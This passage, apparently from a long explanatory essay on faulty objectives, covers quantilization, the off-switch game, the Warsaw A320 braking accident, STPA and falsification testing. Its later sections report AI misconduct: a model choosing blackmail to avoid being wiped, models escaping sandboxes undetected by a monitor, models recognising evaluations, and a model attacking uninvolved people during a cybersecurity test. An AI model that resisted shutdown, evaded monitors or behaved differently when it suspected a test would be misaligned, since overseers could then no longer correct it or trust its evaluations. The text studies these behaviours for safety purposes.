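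Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the unwritten part of the designer's intent can reduce an action's value by any amount but raise it only by a limited amount. If the reverse is true, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee.

Carey also trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simple games with faulty objectives. The quantilizers beat full optimisation in all three, because the optimisers exploited the faults. They did clearly better than plain imitation in only one game, with $q = 1\%$, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was video pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey had 380 recorded games of pinball, so the best 1% would be about four games, which is very little to learn from.

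Best-of-$n$ sampling, a close relative of the quantilizer, is used in practice. It returns one of $n$ samples from the original model, so it returns any given answer at most $n$ times as often as that model would. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$.

Developers also commonly limit the KL divergence from the original model during reinforcement learning, but this gives a much weaker guarantee than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ has a divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6. If a designer permits that much divergence without capping each action's probability, a one-in-a-billion disaster can become about 25% likely, because the divergence is an average over actions and the system can use all of it to make one action more likely.

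*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies three methods of choosing among sampled answers. It proves that expected true reward has at most one peak as the choice favors high-scoring answers more strongly, and it derives conditions for stopping at that peak. Stopping there requires a one-time calibration on samples of the true reward, which may have to come from a stronger model acting as a judge. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers about which the reward model is uncertain. This works to the extent that uncertainty is low for typical answers and high for those that exploit the reward model's errors.

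Khattar and colleagues tested softer selection on their robot, which chose at random among 75 candidates but favoured those with higher scores. When the checker's simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% of tasks and cut episodes with violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The gain was smaller with noisy object positions, and no single setting was best for every kind of error. Even choosing the top score was slightly better on average than taking the network's first suggestion. The large reversals occurred in particular groups of tasks. In one group involving simulated human hands, going from 30 to 75 candidates reduced safe completion from 82% to 70%.

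Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a general limit on optimisation is probably not worthwhile, because it makes an agent worse at everything. It is more favourable to limiting the planning horizon, so that training ignores outcomes beyond a short period and relies on an overseer's approval instead. It cites experiments in which this prevented language-model agents from learning multi-step reward hacks. But the overseer has to judge whether a step is sensible without seeing where it leads.

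### Treating the written objective as evidence

The remedies so far accept the written objective and restrict what the system does with it. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues instead treat the objective as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They compare this to conversation, where "some of the apples are red" usually implies that some are not.

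In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps taken or the amount of grass crossed. The designer writes weights $\tilde w$ with a particular environment $\tilde M$ in mind. The robot then works out how probable it is that the designer's true weights are $w$:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

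- $\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows the written weights in $\tilde M$.
- $\beta$ expresses how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing objectives.
- $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every objective the designer could have written, so that a candidate gets no credit for approving of everything.
- $P(w)$ is the probability before the robot saw the written objective.

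A candidate $w$ is therefore probable if, in the environment the designer had in mind, the written objective leads to behaviour that also scores highly under $w$.

The test world, Lavaland, is a grid. The designer considers only maps with grass, dirt paths and a target, and writes an objective that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets a map with lava. Since no behaviour on the original maps involves lava, the weight on lava cancels out of the formula. The robot therefore treats the written objective as giving no information about lava and keeps its prior beliefs about it.

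The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose the route through the lava carries a time penalty of 6 and the detour one of 10, and the robot assigns a 2% chance to lava adding a further penalty of 100. The lava route's average penalty is 8, so a robot that minimizes the average drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined the inference with risk-averse planning, which gives extra weight to bad possibilities. Their robot went around the lava, while a robot that optimized the objective as written went straight through. The combination also worked when the designer had given the robot no lava detector and it had to rely on raw sensor readings.

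This method makes the robot too cautious. It has no more information about a harmless marble floor than about lava, so it avoids both. Calculating $\tilde Z$ exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it requires solving a planning problem for every objective the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used approximations even on small grids, and according to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the method does not scale to large, complex settings. Language models that follow requests as people mean them do something similar on an enormous scale, but without explicit probabilities that people could inspect.

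### Deferring to an off-switch

Uncertainty about the objective can also give a machine a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out the argument in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action with value $U$ to a human, and its only aim is to do what is valuable to her, but it is unsure what $U$ is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational human who knows $U$ allows the action when $U$ is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of $\max(U, 0)$, and

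$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The right side is the best the robot can do without her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad. The last column of the table shows how often the human can make the wrong choice before the robot does better by disabling the switch.

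| Robot's probability that the action is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | any error |

A robot that is certain of the objective has no reason to defer to a human who makes even occasional mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and argue that refusing to defer is sometimes right. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

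*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that a robot cannot always trust people to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people have limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty may not be sufficient, because in the table a robot with a 1% doubt disables the switch if it expects people to be wrong 3% of the time.

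A robot may also become sure of a false objective as it learns, if the objectives it considers don't include the true one. It then has no reason to wait. Turner and colleagues mention this dependence on a correct model of human rewards as a weakness of the approach, and present their own penalty as a way to encourage passivity without relying on such a model.

More fundamentally, the argument assumes a robot that already wants what is good for the human. It shows that such a robot has a reason to accept correction, but not how to build it. The Claude model that chose blackmail, for example, treated the plan to wipe it as an obstacle to its assigned goal rather than as evidence that the goal might be wrong.

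### Revising the objective during operation

Designers can revise an objective after they see what it does, and this is probably the most widely used remedy. Engineers retune weights after watching a simulated response, and companies adjust what their recommendation systems reward. How well revision works depends on how fast the system changes the world and how soon people notice.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model to let the human replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, this does not help in the worst case. Between two checks, the robot could destroy any amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, so the safest choice is to switch the robot off immediately.

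They therefore assumed an efficient robot, which reduces attributes omitted from the proxy only as much as it must to improve the included ones. If the proxy includes the attributes where an extra unit of resources would currently do the most good, such a robot is certain to improve true utility for a while. The human must choose a new proxy before that period ends.

Timing matters in the three-goods example. The goods start at 2, 2 and 8 units, the proxy counts only the first two, and the robot moves one unit of labour an hour away from the third. True utility peaks after 4 hours and returns to its starting value after about 6 hours 56 minutes. A designer who checks every 4 hours can stop the robot at the peak, but one who checks every 8 hours finds the third good gone. If the robot works ten times as fast, utility peaks after 24 minutes and the gain is gone after 42 minutes.

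A designer can remove this time pressure by combining revision with a limit on side effects. The proxy then contains only the good that people most need more of and the good they can best spare, and the robot must hold everything else constant.

| Stage | Units of each good | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| start | 2, 2, 8 | 3.47 |
| proxy counts goods 1 and 3 | 5, 2, 5 | 3.91 |
| proxy counts goods 2 and 3 | 5, 3.5, 3.5 | 4.11 |
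| proxy counts goods 1 and 2 | 4.25, 4.25, 3.5 | 4.15 |

Every proxy in the table omits something, yet true utility rises at each stage and approaches the maximum of 4.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this procedure reaches the best outcome in their model if utility and the resource constraint have suitably regular shapes. The human must judge at every stage which attributes matter most, including ones that are hard to measure, such as community well-being on a content platform. The robot must also not interfere with the revisions.

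Late feedback weakens even an automatic correction. Overman and Bayati proved that if reports of harm arrive up to $D$ steps late, their upper limit on average harm after $t$ steps rises by $D/(t+1)$. A 50-step delay raises the limit by about five percentage points after 1,000 steps and half a point after 10,000. Harm done before the average recovers may be permanent.

Revising a deployed system's reward function can introduce new faults. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the new function therefore needs extensive testing, which may mean suspending the system, so they leave the original objective alone and add a separate learned penalty. Correcting a reward also doesn't undo harm already done. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a factory robot with a faulty reward breaks an expensive machine, which stays broken even if the designers correct the reward at once.

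## How can a faulty objective be found before it does harm?

Correcting an objective after it has done damage is often too late, and some faults stay hidden because every component works. When a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993, its main braking devices stayed inactive for nine seconds, as their specification required.

Pilots slow an A320 with wheel brakes, with ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift) and with reversers that direct the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's computers block them until they detect a landing. According to the official investigation, *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the spoilers needed either a load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing-gear leg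 or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both. The reversers needed both legs compressed, and the crew could not override either lock.

The pilot banked to the right against an expected crosswind, so the right leg touched first, 770 m along a 2,800 m runway. The left leg registered touchdown nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. The spoilers and reversers started to work only then, and the wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, followed about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died.

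The aircraft weighed 58.9 tonnes, so in a level landing each leg would reach a load of 6,300 kg once the wheels carried about 21% of the weight, with the wings still holding up the rest. If the left leg takes only 30% of the load on the main wheels, it doesn't reach 6,300 kg until the wheels carry 36% of the weight. A fast, banked landing therefore takes longer to put the required load on both legs, yet pilots most need the brakes when they land fast on a short stretch of wet runway.

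The commission blamed mainly the crew's decisions, not the logic. The crew approached about 20 knots fast, as their manual allowed when the wind was changing sharply, and they did not react to a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit. They could still have abandoned the landing. The manual did not explain how much extra runway the added speed would require, and water on the runway weakened the braking. But the delay also mattered. The aircraft slowed from 154 to 72 knots over the last 1,275 m. If it had slowed at that average rate from the first touch, it would have stopped about 40 m before the end of the runway.

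The braking logic was a fixed rule that compared sensor readings with thresholds and did not search for ways to satisfy them. The case is still relevant to optimisers because the thresholds were a proxy for being on the ground, much as the thermometer by the fireplace was a proxy for a warm house. A fixed rule fails in this way only when circumstances happen to separate the proxy from the intent. Such circumstances can be rare, and this aircraft had completed 6,721 flights. An optimiser, however, moves towards them whenever doing so improves its objective.

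Verification, which compares a product with its written requirements, could not have caught the fault, because the spoiler logic met those requirements. A version that released the spoilers at a load of 5,000 kg on each landing gear leg would have failed verification, though it might have done better at Warsaw.

Walsh, Dong and Tumer (2019) argue in *Towards a Theory for Unintended Consequences in Engineering Design* that conventional failure analysis ignores harm of this kind because it looks for things that break. In one of their examples, a rule introduced after the Titanic disaster required ships to carry more lifeboats, and the extra lifeboats made one ship so unstable that it capsized. Designers miss such consequences because their knowledge and time are limited. Sometimes one team member sees the problem, but the others dismiss the warning.

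### Starting from the harm

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure to control a system. Such a failure can happen even when every component works. The heated room is simple enough to illustrate the method's four steps.

1. The analysts list the losses that nobody will accept, then the conditions that could lead to them. In the room, a resident might fall ill or the house might burn down. The corresponding hazards are a temperature below 16 °C while somebody is in the room, and a hot heater with something lying on it.
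2. They draw the control loop, including what each part knows. The residents choose the settings, the controller sets the power, the heater warms the room and the thermometer reports back. The controller knows the temperature and the time, but not whether anybody is in the room.
3. They take each action the controller can perform and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, and write a requirement to prevent it.

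The table applies the third step to one action, lowering the power.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example in the heated room |
|---|---|
| The controller does not lower the power | bedding has fallen on the heater, which stays at 2 kW |
| It lowers the power when it should not | a baby is asleep in the room |
| It lowers the power too early or too late | the room cools an hour before the residents leave it |
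| It keeps the power low for too long, or not long enough | the heater is still off at 3 a.m. |

In the fourth step, the analysts find several possible explanations for the case of the sleeping baby. The thermometer may hang in a warm spot, or the controller may be working correctly and lowering the power because its objective stops counting discomfort at 10 p.m. With the second explanation, they have found the fault in the time horizon without solving the optimal control problem, and they can require that the room stay above 16 °C whenever it is occupied. Enforcing this requirement would take a measurement the controller lacks, because it cannot detect people.

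At Warsaw, the first row of such a table would have been "the spoilers do not deploy when the aircraft is on the runway". Looking for causes of that failure quickly leads to landings on one leg, though this is easy to see after the accident. The commission recommended that Airbus examine an emergency override, but an override would restore some of the danger of deploying the devices in flight, so it would need the same analysis.

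STPA depends on the list made in its first step. If nobody includes damp, the later steps will not cover the walls. STPA also gives no probabilities, so the analysts still have to decide which of the many scenarios to spend money on.

### Looking for bad optima

If an objective will be given to an optimiser, a designer can check it more directly by optimising it first and looking at the result. A single graph of the 30-year whaling plan is enough to show that something is wrong with the last day's harvest, even to someone who knows no theory of discounting. The most useful quantities to check are those in the model but not in the objective, because Russell expected these to go to extremes. The designer can list them and mark any that end at a limit.

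A designer who cannot find the exact optimum can still optimise harder in simulation than the deployed system will. In Pan and colleagues' traffic study, only the larger networks parked their cars on the slip road. A company that planned to deploy a small network could therefore first train a much larger one on the same reward, which would take only extra computing time. Extrapolating from weaker systems is less reliable, because failures can appear suddenly, as that one did. The developer of the most capable model available has no stronger one to test with, but can test the model with more attempts, time or freedom than customers will give it.

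Engineers can also check an objective by varying its weights and seeing how properties left out of it change. The three stirred tanks show why this is useful. Suppose the engineers expect the process to stay stable if any one sensor fails and reads zero. The table shows results for the optimal controller, recalculated for each of four weights on the final product's deviation. The second column gives the rate at which the slowest disturbance fades with all sensors working.

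| Weight | Fading rate per hour, healthy sensors | Oscillation after the first sensor fails |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.5 | halves every 1.8 hours |
| 4,096 | 2.1 | halves every 5.6 hours |
| 8,000 | 2.3 | halves every 39 hours |
| 13,824 | 2.5 | doubles every 9 hours |

The values in the second column improve steadily, so an engineer who looked only at them would keep raising the weight. Those in the third column worsen throughout, and the system becomes unstable at a weight of about 8,900. Walsh and colleagues use the same mathematics, in which a small change in a parameter completely alters a system's behaviour, to explain how minor design decisions can have large unintended effects. Here the sweep reveals the problem well before the threshold, but only because it includes the third column.

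Engineers can easily check three sensors by hand, but for larger systems they automate the search, a technique called falsification. They write the expectation as a formula that returns a positive number if the system meets it and a negative number if it does not. A program then looks for the conditions that make the number as small as possible, using changes in the number as a guide. For the A320, the expectation might be that braking starts within two seconds of the first touch. The program would vary the bank, the wind, the speed and the water on the runway. Every simulated landing would obey the braking logic, and the program would look for those in which braking still started too late.

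The UK's AISI recently used AI models as the search program. Its researchers had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their written reasoning. Any escape was expected to set off an alarm. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

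The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The model was also a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. The comparison between models is useful to a designer because someone who had tested the same monitor only with earlier models would have thought much better of it. A search may find nothing because the searcher is weak, so the searcher should be at least as capable as the system that will later face the same rules.

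### What a simulation leaves out

All these searches run inside a model, often built by the same people who wrote the objective. If a landing simulator always puts both legs down together, no search will find the Warsaw landing. The designers of the Boston cars could not have found the seagull problem in a simulator without seagulls. A strong optimiser may also find faults that exist only in the simulator, like the physics bug that the simulated walking robot exploited. Finding these faults wastes time but does no harm.

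Standard tests of AI systems have similar gaps. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that research benchmarks fail to capture the complexity of the real world, and that evaluations of a system's values can give very different results depending on simple details of their design. Varying those details is equivalent to varying the weights. If a model looks honest under one wording and dishonest under another, the first result alone is weak evidence that the model is honest.

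Some harms appear only at a scale larger than a test. Walsh and colleagues note that the designers of the internal combustion engine knew it emitted carbon dioxide, but did not predict what the emissions would do to the atmosphere. An engineer could have tested one engine for a lifetime without finding out. Their other main example is violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, which false stories on Facebook helped to provoke. They model the violence as a self-reinforcing loop and simulate how the number of incidents grows. But they had to invent the numbers, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism, and Facebook could not have used it to predict how bad the violence would get.

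Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own assessment that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The second limitation does not apply to tests of heaters or aircraft, because they cannot recognise a test.

### When the system suspects a test

In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's report on AISI's December 2026 findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

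A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that does believe it may behave no differently. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) describes the danger as a system that can both deceive and recognise tests. Such a system could look harmless throughout its evaluation and act differently once people rely on it.

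The table shows how much weaker a clean result could be as evidence when a model may suspect it is being tested. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some harmful tendency. A single run would expose a harmful model 90% of the time if the model suspected nothing, and a harmless model always passes. The table assumes the worst case, in which a harmful model behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

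| Share of runs in which the model suspects a test | Tester's suspicion after one clean run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 43% | 5.1% |
| 96% | 9.7% |

If the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, one clean run barely reduces the tester's suspicion that the model is harmful. A hundred independent clean runs would reduce it to 0.3%, but the runs are unlikely to be independent in the way this requires. The 4% in which the model suspects nothing may well be the dullest ones, which give it no opportunity to misbehave, because a scenario dramatic enough to tempt a harmful model also looks like a test.

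The 43% comes from a different measurement. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity go through transcripts of its behavioural audits. A judge then scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the scoring threshold, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. The criticism is fair, because a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test makes the audit too optimistic, while one that plays along with an obviously fictional crime makes it too pessimistic, and the 43% could include transcripts of both kinds.

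Testers can try to measure directly whether a model can tell when it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, AISI's Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company. They looked for sabotage of safety research, and also examined how well the models could tell an evaluation from real use and how often they tried to.

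Much of this work depends on models writing down what they suspect, which is becoming less reliable. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model with this ability can presumably also notice a test without writing that down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who report these findings in the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

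Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals. They could then look for suspicion that a model does not express, and could also steer its internal activity during tests, as evaluators did with Claude Mythos Preview. If the model's behaviour stays the same when they suppress its sense of being tested, the clean result regains some credibility. But the testers then have to trust that the steering removed the suspicion and changed nothing else.

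Harmful behaviour in a test is more reliable evidence than the absence of it. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.
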